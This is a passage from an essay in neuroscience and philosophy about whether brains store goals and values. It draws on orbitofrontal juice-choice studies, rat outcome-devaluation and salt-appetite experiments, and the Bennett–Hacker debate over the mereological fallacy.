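Chosen juice cells are better candidates for a stored goal, because their firing identifies the juice the monkey chose. But their signal was strongest at the end of the trial, when it could no longer affect that choice. The juice each cell indicates also depends on which juices are in use. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016) recorded a cell that was highly active when a monkey chose lemon Kool-Aid. In the next block, which used different juices, the same cell was highly active when the monkey chose grape juice. To read or change the monkey's goal through this cell, a researcher would first have to find out which juice it currently stood for.

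The monkey's behaviour cannot show that value itself is its goal and juice only a means to it, because any animal with consistent preferences will look as if it is maximising value, whatever happens in its brain. The value signal differs from a thermostat's setting because no particular level of value makes the monkey stop. In the curve fitted to its choices, only the ratio between the offers matters, so doubling the value of both juices would not change its choice.

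It therefore makes more sense to treat value as a means of choosing between goals. An experimenter could still change what an animal pursues by changing the value it assigns to an option. Raising the apparent value of apple juice could make a monkey choose it over grape juice, but only if something else in the monkey's brain already identifies apple juice as a possible goal.

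## Whether value is stored or worked out at the moment of choice

In the juice experiments, researchers assume that a monkey's brain works out what each drink is worth and compares the results. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains may seldom choose this way. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods and does not shift with the alternatives. They accept that a brain may calculate such a number when it has to, but doubt that it does so by default.

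Their argument has four premises. First, economists use value to describe choices, and neuroscientists assumed it also exists in the brain. Second, anything that influences choice will correlate with value. Third, researchers cannot measure value apart from preference. Fourth, people and animals can choose sensibly without using value.

### Value as a description of choices

Bernoulli introduced the idea in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a coin game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average winnings (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), so the average is infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli suggested that the value of money to a person grows more slowly than the amount. If value is the logarithm of the winnings, the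 average value of the game is

Σ (½)ⁿ log(2ⁿ⁻¹) = log 2,

which is the value of a certain $2.

This description can be useful even if nobody calculates a logarithm. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he understood geometry but need not. Most economists claim no more than this, but neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, generally assumed that the brain does the calculation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a recent model of the orbitofrontal cortex, still starts from the idea that the brain reduces a complicated decision to one dimension by assigning values to the options.

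Hayden and Niv are right that consistent choices cannot show that a brain computes value, and their opponents agree. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), from Padoa-Schioppa's group, write in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* that measures of behaviour are not enough to verify that it does. But a brain that chooses consistently may still compute value, so settling the question takes evidence from inside the brain.

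### Signals that resemble value

Neural recordings are hard to interpret because a large reward also attracts attention, speeds up movement and prompts learning. Any of these could make a neuron fire more for better options.

A neuron might identify the options without tracking their value. Suppose an experiment uses three foods, and a neuron fires at a different rate for each. Two of the six possible rankings of those rates follow the order of the foods' values, one rising and one falling, so a third of such neurons would look as if they tracked value by chance. This objection is much weaker when there are more options. With six, only 2 of the 720 possible rankings follow the order of value, and the juice experiments used many combinations of type and amount.

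Human brain imaging has a similar weakness. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes evidence that the same regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. A common scale would produce this pattern, but each point in the image averages over so many neurons that a separate group could be handling each kind of good.

Hayden and Niv go further and say that value is by definition a summary of choices, so anything that affects choices must correlate with it. This is a good reason not to rely on correlations alone, but it is less of a problem for the stimulation experiments, in which a weak current biased monkeys towards whichever juice had the wider range of values. A general increase in attention or effort would not obviously cause this bias.

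### Measuring value without measuring preference

Even if some neurons' firing matched a monkey's preferences perfectly, a researcher would need a case where value and preference differ to show that the neurons track value. People can come to prefer an item merely because an experimenter has directed their attention to it, which should not change what the item is worth. Hayden and Niv report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with such preferences. This activity may track preference, or the item may really have become more valuable to the person. If value is only what choices reveal, no experiment could determine which explanation is right.

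They call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside standard for checking an estimate of value. A related danger is that the concept of value becomes empty. If a monkey's value for apple juice can change after every trial to fit whatever it chose, "it valued the apple juice more" adds nothing to "it chose the apple juice".

In the juice experiments, though, the concept of value does add something, because an exchange rate measured with one drop of grape juice predicts what the monkey will do when offered two. The relativity problem also undermines Hayden and Niv's suggestion that a true value signal should stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference in this way, because a researcher must already know that the value has not changed to apply that test.

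### Choosing without values

People can compare options without giving each one a value. Someone choosing between two flats might take the cheaper one if their sizes are within 5 square metres of each other, and the larger one otherwise. Flat A has 50 square metres and costs £900 a month, B has 54 and costs £1,000, and C has 58 and costs £1,100. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first flat is cheaper and nearly as large. But she prefers C to A, because C is 8 square metres larger. No set of values for the three flats could produce these choices, since A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

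People seem to use such rules. When laboratory participants can choose what to look up, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, rather than adding up everything about one option first.

A brain could also learn a policy directly. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. The actor learns how strongly to favour each action, favouring it more after a positive prediction error and less after a negative one.

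Suppose four actions, such as pressing four different levers, yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that starts by choosing all four equally often will expect 2.25 drops, so the prediction errors are −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. It will come to favour the last two. If it happens to choose the third more often at first, that tendency may grow until it never chooses anything else. The critic then expects three drops, the error is zero and learning stops. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with made-up tendencies:

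| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops of juice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tendency partway through learning | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Tendency at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

You can't tell from the last row how many drops each action yields. Actions yielding 0, 0, 3 and 3 drops could have left the same tendencies, as could actions yielding 1, 2, 30 and 3. You can't get the numbers from the critic's estimate of three drops either, because that estimate is for the whole situation. The tendencies still correlate with the number of drops, at 0.67 partway through and 0.52 at the end, so a neuron that tracked the tendencies would look like a slightly noisy value neuron.

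Removing the third action would distinguish these possibilities. An animal that had learned the value of each action would switch to the fourth, while one with only the final tendencies would have no reason to prefer the fourth to the first.

The firing of the monkeys' offer value cells rises in proportion to the amount of juice offered, even when the monkey turns the juice down, so these cells do not look like these final tendencies. A policy could still depend on the amounts the monkey sees, so the recordings do not rule out direct learning. But the more closely a policy's internal quantities track the worth of each option separately, the less they differ from values.

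Hayden and Niv also cite experiments with people. In one, participants chose between two options and then saw the payoffs of both. Their behaviour and brain activity suggested that they raised their preference for one option while lowering it for the other, as if they were learning which to favour rather than how much each paid.

In another experiment, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, which was a mistake because the other option sometimes gave a reward and never a punishment. Policy learning can explain this mistake, since the less punishing option had been the better choice in its original pair.

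A value that rescales to the range on offer, like the value signals in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, can also explain the result. If the worse option in each pair scores 0 and the better one scores 1, the less rewarding option scores 0 and the less punishing one scores 1. The experiment is therefore evidence against a fixed scale of value, but not against every kind of value.

### How a swarm picks a nest

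A honeybee swarm can choose a good nest site without ever fully judging the options. About twenty features of a site matter, such as its size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and judges even those poorly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals its quality to the other bees. Sites then compete for supporters, and support attracts more support until one site wins.

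A rough calculation shows that one scout needs to know little about a site. If twenty features matter equally and vary independently, the score of a scout who accurately checks four of them correlates with the site's overall quality at √(4/20), or about 0.45. If fifty scouts each checked four features at random, their average score would correlate at about 0.96, although no bee calculates that average.

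Hayden and Niv think brains may decide in a similar way, with groups of neurons racing to a threshold. A researcher who recorded from one group would find activity that correlated with value but reflected only part of it. By the end, the number of bees supporting a site is also a poor record of its quality, because almost all the bees support the winning site, much as the actor's tendencies end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

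Still, each scout reduces several features to one signal of quality. The swarm therefore shows that a system can choose without working out a full value for each option, but not that it can choose without any evaluation.

### A test by adding juice

Hayden and Niv propose an experiment that could support the existence of a value signal. If neurons track value on a common scale, they should respond to two 0.1 ml offers of juice presented together as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer. The combination has to be new to the animal, because the neurons might otherwise have learned to respond to it as another item.

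They were responding to an experiment by Rich and Wallis, who showed monkeys pictures that stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. A decoder could identify the amount from orbitofrontal activity, but it might have been distinguishing four outcomes without any information about how much better one was than another. Such a decoder could not compare the values of two new pictures.

Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test, and no exact version seems to have appeared since. The closest experiment is in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019), published two years before their paper. Monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks in varying amounts. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a mix of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape. A neuron that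 tracks value should respond equally to these two bundles and more to any bundle the monkey prefers to them, even one with less than 0.8 ml of blackcurrant.

Of 325 neurons that were active when monkeys chose between a bundle and an empty option, 139 (43 per cent) met criteria of this kind. Some of these fired less for better bundles instead of more. A neuron that tracked only one of the juices would have failed the criteria, as would most neurons that only identified the bundles.

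In one respect, this test is better than the one Hayden and Niv propose, because a neuron that tracked the total volume of juice would pass theirs without tracking value. But it does not show how neurons respond when two separate offers appear together. It also does not address the relativity problem, because the researchers used the monkeys' preferences to decide which bundles were equal.

A neuron could encode value and still fail the addition test. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, people bid less for bundles of foods and other goods than the sum of their bids for the separate items, and the discount grew as the items became more valuable. If monkeys treat pairs of offers the same way, a value neuron would respond less to two offers of 0.1 ml than to one of 0.2 ml. A fair test would compare the neuron's response to the pair with its response to a single offer that the monkey values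 equally.

### Making a food unattractive

Dickinson's lever-pressing test, known as outcome devaluation, is a more direct way to find out whether an animal has stored the value of an action. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer brings food. If it did, the rat could learn from tasting the pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and a fall in pressing would not reveal what it knew beforehand.

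Suppose pressing brings a pellet half the time, and a hungry rat values a pellet at 10. The rat may have learned that pressing is worth 5 and stored only that number. Nothing happens to the number while the rat fills up on pellets, because it isn't pressing, so it will press as much as before. Or the rat may work out the worth of pressing each time:

value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × current worth of outcome.

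The calculated value of pressing is 0.5 × 10 = 5 when the rat is hungry. Once the rat is full, a pellet is worth nothing to it, so the value falls to 0 and the rat should stop pressing at once.

Psychologists call behaviour that adjusts in this way goal-directed, as opposed to habitual, and the same rat can show both. The blog post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* cites a 1982 finding that after very extensive training, rats keep pressing for a food they no longer want.

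Hayden and Niv's policy learner resembles the rat with a habit. A tendency to press, learned from past prediction errors, contains no information about pellets, so it can't change when the pellets lose their appeal. Direct policy learning therefore can't fully explain the behavior of an animal that passes the test. But the animal doesn't need a common scale of value either. It could stop pressing because it no longer wants pellets, without comparing their value to that of water.

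### What orbitofrontal damage changes

In the version for monkeys, the animals learn that some objects bring their favourite food and others bring a food they like less. They then eat their fill of the favourite food and choose between the objects. Healthy monkeys usually switch to the objects that bring the other food. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025), monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex typically keep choosing the objects that bring the favourite food.

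The damaged monkeys had learned which objects brought food as well as the others did, but they seem to have lost the ability to let the food's current worth affect their choice of object. This fits the results from Schoenbaum's laboratory, where rats without the lateral orbitofrontal cortex chose normally between pellets but did not adjust when a food lost its value. It also fits the finding stated in the title of Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*. The brain calculates cached values during earlier experience and stores them, whereas it estimates inferred values when needed, from what it knows about causes and effects.

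Barack describes an experiment in which Murray and colleagues temporarily silenced parts of the central orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. Silencing the front part impaired the monkeys' choices only if it happened after the meal, while silencing the back part impaired them only if it happened before. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* reports that the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is likewise essential for updating the value of a food but not for choosing based on the updated value.

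One area mattered only during the meal, which would be hard to explain if monkeys worked out everything at the moment of choice. Their brains seem to update something as they eat and store the update for later. This might be the food's current value, which the front part then combines with knowledge of which object brings that food.

### Rats that approached what they had avoided

When an animal eats too much of a food, it directly experiences the food becoming less appealing. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a value could change without that experience. They trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to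 turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever and sound came before sugar solution, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever. Nothing followed a third lever.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that make the body act as if it urgently needs salt. The next day they presented the levers again, without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active.

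At that point the rats had only ever found such strong salt disgusting. When the researchers later gave them the solution, the rats showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues and licking their paws. Days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they lost much of their interest in the lever.

A value stored from experience cannot explain this, because all the rats' experience of the lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the brain combines what it has learned with the state of the body when the cue appears. For a cue followed immediately by its outcome, their formula is roughly

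V = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ depends on bodily need. Suppose r is −2. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V stays at −2. If κ rises to 150, its logarithm is about 5 and V becomes 3. The formula has to add the two terms, because multiplying a negative value by any positive number leaves it negative.

However, a κ that applied to every cue would have made all three levers more attractive. It must apply only to cues for salt, so the rats must have learned that this lever meant saltiness as well as something bad. Earlier experiments described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* support this. Rats that had drunk a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt later sought out that liquid when they needed salt, even when it contained none.

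In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The combination of the salt lever and a need for salt raised Fos sharply in the nucleus accumbens and several connected regions. Fos more than tripled in the orbitofrontal cortex, but with so few animals this increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

### A need that does not reach the lever

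Rats do not always manage this. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts the result with one from Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn that an outcome is good in a particular state.

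The post suggests that the delay may explain the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing for food after they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get it. Being full seems to have affected the last step before the food but not the earlier one.

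Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and began to feel nauseous only when he saw the stalls.

The salt rats' behaviour was also not pursuit of salt. The lever always retracted before the salt arrived, and nothing the rats did to it brought the salt sooner. Gnawing it was therefore not a way to get salt, and the rats' attraction to the lever may have been automatic.

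Dickinson and a colleague tested this more carefully in 1983. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For others, the doors were swapped. When the researchers later made the rats need salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although pressing had brought salt for only one of them. Both pressed more than they would have without the need, so it made them more active without directing them to the action that had produced salt.

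The salt rats may have had some relevant experience after all. As the post points out, they may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary food was probably a little salty. They could have learned then that salt is good when they need it, and applied this to a much stronger solution.

### Where the opponents agree

Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum disagree about whether the orbitofrontal cortex mainly computes value or maps the task, but they agree on several points in *Dialogue on economic choice, learning theory, and neuronal representations* (2015). What economists call a good may correspond to what learning theorists call an outcome. Both researchers think that the value of a good or outcome is subjective, that it falls when the outcome loses its appeal, and that the brain computes it when needed rather than storing it.

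Many of their other differences remained unresolved. Padoa-Schioppa, quoted by Barack, says that the values in economic choice and those in learning theory in principle "have nothing to do with one another", because his monkeys have finished learning by the time they choose. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) take nearly the opposite view of what the region's value signals are for in rats.

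Hayden and Niv are closer to this common ground than the title of their paper suggests. They draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct their preferences when asked for them. So all four neuroscientists doubt that the brain looks up values in a stored list. They disagree about whether it has to compute a value at all to make a choice. The recordings of bundles and the stimulation experiments make it likely that monkeys compute something like a value when they choose between juices. These results are weak evidence about choices between things as different as an orange and a car, which may never need a common scale.

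### What would have to be stored

If the brain works out values when it needs them, it still has to work them out from something. A comparison of the salt and thirst experiments separates three ingredients:

| | Salt cue | Lever for sugar water |
|---|---|---|
| What the rat has learned to expect | Strong salt | Sugar water |
| Bodily need during the test | Salt | Water |
| Link between the need and the outcome | Works at once | Works only after the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty |

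The rat's expectation is clearly stored, since it comes from training days earlier. The need doesn't have to be stored in memory, because the body signals it. When an animal is short of salt, the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II rise in the blood and act on receptors in the brain. How the brain combines expectation and need may be partly inborn, as the salt experiment suggests, and partly learned.

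*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* offers one way to combine them, by adding to reinforcement learning a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, this drive is the square of the distance:

drive = (ideal level − current level)²,

and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it. Let the ideal salt level be 10, and let a squirt of salt water add 4. A rat already at 10 goes to 14, its drive rises from 0 to 16, and the reward is −16. A rat at 5 goes to 9, its drive falls from 25 to 1, and the reward is 24. The same rule and the same salt water produce disgust in one case and attraction in the other.

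The ideal level works like a thermostat's setting. It could be a stored goal, if some distinct state in the brain specified it, or it could equally be just the level at which opposing processes in the body balance. Either way, it specifies a condition of the body and doesn't direct the rat to a particular lever.

This makes it harder to predict what an animal will pursue by examining its brain. The injections made the salt rats approach the lever without changing anything they had learned about it, so a researcher who read every learned value in their brains the day before would have wrongly concluded that they would avoid it. To predict what they did, she would also have needed to know that they associated the lever with saltiness, how their brains respond to a need for salt, and that the need was about to arise.

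Even if the brain computes values only at the moment of choice, it may store the goal that results. Once a rat has worked out that the left well is better, it can go there without repeating the calculation at every step. The orbitofrontal pattern in Basu's rats appeared around the time they set off and lasted until they reached the well. A pattern like that could specify the goal for a few seconds, even if nothing in the brain had specified it before the rat chose.

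## The objection that looking for goals in the brain is a category mistake

If a pattern in a rat's orbitofrontal cortex specified the left well for a few seconds and steered the rat there, it would count as a stored goal in the sense used so far. Some philosophers would object that no brain activity could be the rat's goal, whatever the experiments showed. They would compare a researcher who looks for a goal among neurons to Ryle's visitor, who looked for the university among the colleges.

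The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker gave the best-known version of this objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). It concerns what we can sensibly say about parts of an animal. A separate and stronger argument is that a goal is a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in certain ways, and that there is therefore no goal in the brain to find.

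### What a neuron cannot do

Applied to goals, Bennett and Hacker's argument goes like this:

1. We learn what "wanting" and "intending" mean by learning what behaviour justifies saying that an animal wants or intends something.
2. So it makes sense to say that something wants water only if it is the kind of thing that could show this in its behaviour, for example by searching for water and drinking it.
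3. A whole rat can do this, but a neuron or a brain region cannot.
4. So "the orbitofrontal cortex wants water" is not a false statement that an experiment could correct. It is confused, and makes no sense.

Bennett and Hacker call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker explain that the mistake is to misapply a word, which leads to bad arguments but is not itself an argument, and so is not strictly a fallacy. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, point out that the same rule applies outside psychology, since an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They also deny being behaviourists. On their view, a rat can want water while lying still, as long as it is the kind of creature that could show this in its behaviour.

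None of the experiments described so far depends on saying that a neuron wants something. Bennett and Hacker's claims about information are a bigger problem, because a stored goal has to specify a target. They accept that scientists can derive information from a brain, just as they can work out dates from tree rings, but nobody has encoded the dates in the tree. They argue that a code requires people who agree on its conventions. Similarly, "to discover a mapping is not to discover a map", because a map needs a reader who knows its conventions and uses it to navigate.

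These requirements are reasonable for a paper map, but "representation" in the technical sense used so far only requires the rest of the system to use the information, not to read it as a person reads a map. Bennett and Hacker allow new senses of words. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, lists four ways of using a word that they accept as avoiding the charge: in a derivative sense, by analogy, with a separate meaning, or as a metaphor.

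Their warning still applies to anyone who slips back into the ordinary sense, for example by mistaking evidence that a pattern specifies the left well for evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex knows where the well is and has decided to go there.

### Dennett's reply

Bennett and Hacker's book criticised the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle at length. Both replied in a debate at the American Philosophical Association, and the papers later appeared as a book. *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of that collection, describes two arguments in Dennett's reply. He denies that a sharp line separates questions about concepts from questions about facts, so he thinks discoveries can help determine how we should use a word. He also thinks that parts of the brain resemble people closely enough for us to extend words such as "deciding" to them.

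The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Dennett's claim that parts of our brains engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He thinks that part of a brain can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, without fully believing it, as a young child may only "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor.

Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, while a part of the brain can't point, answer or look puzzled. They add that brain processes resemble believing no more than a brain resembles an ocean, which is also grey and wrinkled and has currents running through it. Dennett therefore has to say which similarities between brain processes and believing matter.

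His answer is to break an ability down into simpler ones. As Balderas Rosas describes the method, a researcher divides a task among subsystems, each less capable than the whole, and keeps dividing until a simple mechanism can do each job. The division is meant to avoid explaining a person's intelligence by positing an equally intelligent little person inside.

A fly, for example, is trying to walk in a certain direction, but the cells in its steering circuit that compare this goal direction with its heading aren't trying to go anywhere. Each cell only has to add up its inputs and fire more when the sum is larger.

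Bennett and Hacker complain that describing brain parts in psychological terms explains nothing. The description of the fly's circuit does explain something and led to testable numerical predictions, but it only states what the activity marks and how the circuit uses it. Adding that the neurons "sort of want" to go east would not improve any of the predictions. Dennett is right that we can explain a goal by dividing up the work among parts, and Bennett and Hacker are right that we can do so without saying that the parts have wants.

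### Searle's reply

Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", meaning what actually exists. He argued that we may learn the word "pain" from the way people behave when they are hurt, but the pain is not the behaviour. Humphries defends Bennett and Hacker in *Do Brains Think?*, on the grounds that they explicitly distinguish the evidence for a mental state from the state itself.

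Searle's distinction is still useful. A rat's running and drinking are our grounds for saying that it wants water, but we cannot tell from them what inside the rat makes it run and drink. Bennett and Hacker accept this, but they disagree with Searle about whether conscious states occur in the brain. He holds that they do, much as digestion occurs in the stomach. They reply that if you open a stomach you can see food being digested, but if you open a brain you can see only what happens there while someone thinks. A woman asked where she decided to get married might say "in the library", but she would not say "in my prefrontal cortex".

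Searle also argued that the supposed mistake is really a category mistake of Ryle's kind, because the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person. The argument about wanting is the same under either name.

He also had a more practical worry, that nobody who accepted Bennett and Hacker's view could investigate how the brain produces visual experience. They answer that scientists can still study which neural structures an animal needs in order to see, and what happens in them when it sees. By the same reasoning, Sarel could still have recorded from bats and Basu could still have disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. Bennett and Hacker would object only to some descriptions of the results.

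Carrie Figdor goes further in *The Nonsense View*, arguing that their criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it do not endorse it. It is awkward to appeal to the correct use of words when neuroscientists routinely say that a cell "prefers" vertical lines and understand each other perfectly well.

### If a goal is a disposition

Suppose researchers follow Bennett and Hacker's advice and say only that the rat wants to drink at the left well, never that its neurons do. A critic could still argue that they have nothing to look for:

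1. To have a goal is to be disposed to act in ways that tend to bring it about, such as heading for the left well from different places and going round a barrier.
2. A disposition is not an item in some part of the animal.
3. So the goal is not in any part of the animal, and there is nothing to find.

This argument is stronger because researchers cannot answer it by choosing their words more carefully. The second premise is plausible. Bennett and Hacker observe that you can ask where the crack in a steel girder is, but not where its strength is. They treat knowledge the same way, as a set of abilities distinct from the brain structures that make them possible.

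But the girder's strength comes from physical features, such as the composition of the steel and the arrangement of its crystals. The philosopher David Armstrong argued in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that every disposition has a basis of this kind. If he is right, a rat's disposition to head for the left well has a physical basis, and researchers can look for it.

The physical basis of a disposition may be spread out or compact. A girder's strength depends on metal throughout its length. A thermostat's tendency to bring a room to 20 degrees also depends on many parts, including the thermometer and the boiler, but the dial alone sets the target. The important question for a brain is whether it has a distinct part that, like the dial, determines which goal the animal pursues.

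For example, two robots might navigate a maze with ten forks and two wells. The first has a memory entry for its destination, currently "left well", and a table showing which way to turn at each fork to reach either well. The second has only a list with one turn for each fork, and those turns lead to the left well. Both robots reach the left well from anywhere in the maze, so they have the same disposition, and in each robot it has a physical basis in memory.

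Suppose the routes to the two wells differ at seven of the forks. You can send the first robot to the other well from anywhere by changing one entry. To redirect the second robot, you have to change seven entries, none of which specifies the destination on its own. The first robot has a stored goal, while the second has a tacit one.

The reply from physical bases therefore refutes the claim that there can't be anything to find in the brain. It does not show that an animal has a stored goal, because a list of turns stored across the brain is also a physical basis.

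The neural basis of a belief or goal may also vary between individuals. Balderas Rosas gives Dennett's example of people who believe that humans have landed on the Moon. They need not share any particular brain state, and one person's brain may change while the belief stays the same. In the flies, activity at the same position in the fan-shaped body sent different individuals in different directions. Every animal in a species could therefore store a goal even if no single decoder could read it in all of them.

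### What an experiment could settle

The argument from dispositions concludes that there is no goal to find in the brain, and experiments can test this. In the flies, moving one patch of activity changed the direction they pursued but left their compass and steering working, just as changing the first robot's destination would. The cricket seems to walk towards a song without such a part. We don't yet know whether Basu's rats have one, because nobody has replaced the orbitofrontal pattern for one well with the pattern for another.

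Now suppose someone does replace the pattern, and the rat takes a sensible new route to the right well. One researcher says she has found the rat's goal in its orbitofrontal cortex. Another says the goal is the rat's disposition to head for the right well, and the first researcher has found only the part of the disposition's basis that determines which of the two wells the rat heads for. They would expect the same result from every further experiment, so no experiment could settle their disagreement. The definition of a stored goal avoids this dispute because it requires only a state that specifies the goal and performs certain functions, whether or not that state *is* the goal.

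Bennett and Hacker insist that no experiment could show whether it makes sense to say that a neuron wants water, because this is a question about meaning. They say the same about their disagreement with Searle over whether a person or a brain is conscious. Dennett would not accept that questions of meaning are so cleanly separate from questions of fact. Bennett and Hacker reply that the theorems of calculus were confirmed by mathematicians' proofs, not by the success of Newton's physics. Even if Dennett is right, the evidence would only gradually show whether a way of talking is useful.

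### A survey about the word "representation"

Most neuroscientists avoid these disputes by saying that brain activity *represents* a goal, not that it wants one. This helps only if they know what they mean by "represents". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this with a survey that 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers completed. The reported statistics imply that about 520 remained in the analysis after exclusions.

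Favela and Machery described imaginary experiments to respondents instead of asking them for definitions. In these experiments, people looked at pictures, such as faces and houses, while researchers recorded from the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Respondents then rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with six statements about the recorded activity: that it represented the stimuli, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them, and processed them.

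The survey had four parts:

| Scenario | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from a single neuron or from the whole area | No detectable difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The activity merely correlated with faces, or the area was also part of a wider network | No detectable difference |
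| The area, which normally responds to faces, responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation |

An overwhelming majority of the neuroscientists and psychologists said that cognition involves representations. But when they judged particular cases, their average answer on whether the brain "represented" the pictures was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Most answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two opposing camps. The respondents were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them.

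In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused. They call it confused because philosophers generally agree that a representation can be wrong, while respondents seemed to treat brain activity like smoke, which can carry information about a fire but can't misrepresent it. Favela and Machery suggest that researchers could reform the concept, eliminate it, or accept its imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene", but they doubt that reform or elimination would succeed.

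The third scenario's result is some evidence against Pohl and colleagues' view that neuroscientists already expect the rest of the brain to use a representation. But Favela and Machery only told respondents that the area belonged to a network, which is weaker than showing that other areas use its activity as information about faces. Many respondents presumably also knew the area's reputation, so they may have assumed more than a correlation even when the scenario described only that.

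Scientists might also be reluctant to speak of misrepresentation because they want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying it has made a mistake. A commenter on the precis suggested this explanation, and the reply conceded that the survey data could not rule it out.

### Richmond's defence of a blurry concept

Andrew Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity counts as a representation, but he denies that they must therefore reform or eliminate the concept, because sorting things into categories is only one use of a scientific concept. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, but they would not agree that traffic is a fluid. A survey that asked them to classify traffic jams would miss what the concept of a fluid contributes to their models. Richmond suggests testing what scientists can predict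 or explain once they describe something as a representation.

The idea of a stored goal has been useful because it gave Mussells Pires and colleagues a reason to expect that suddenly moving the landmark would shift the fly's compass bump but not its goal bump.

However, Richmond's defence is less helpful for finding out whether a brain contains a stored goal. The mathematics of fluids can predict a traffic jam even though traffic is not a fluid. Similarly, the idea of a stored goal might predict behaviour even if the goal is tacit. Researchers do need a way of sorting cases if they want to tell a stored goal from a tacit one.

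### Working with an unclear term

One response is to define representation by explicit tests, as Pohl and colleagues do. Two researchers who disagree about whether a cell represents something can then measure its sensitivity or check whether the brain uses its signal, instead of arguing about what the word means. But researchers may reasonably choose different tests. Baker and colleagues require an exclusive causal role, for example, so they might reject a signal that Pohl and colleagues would accept.

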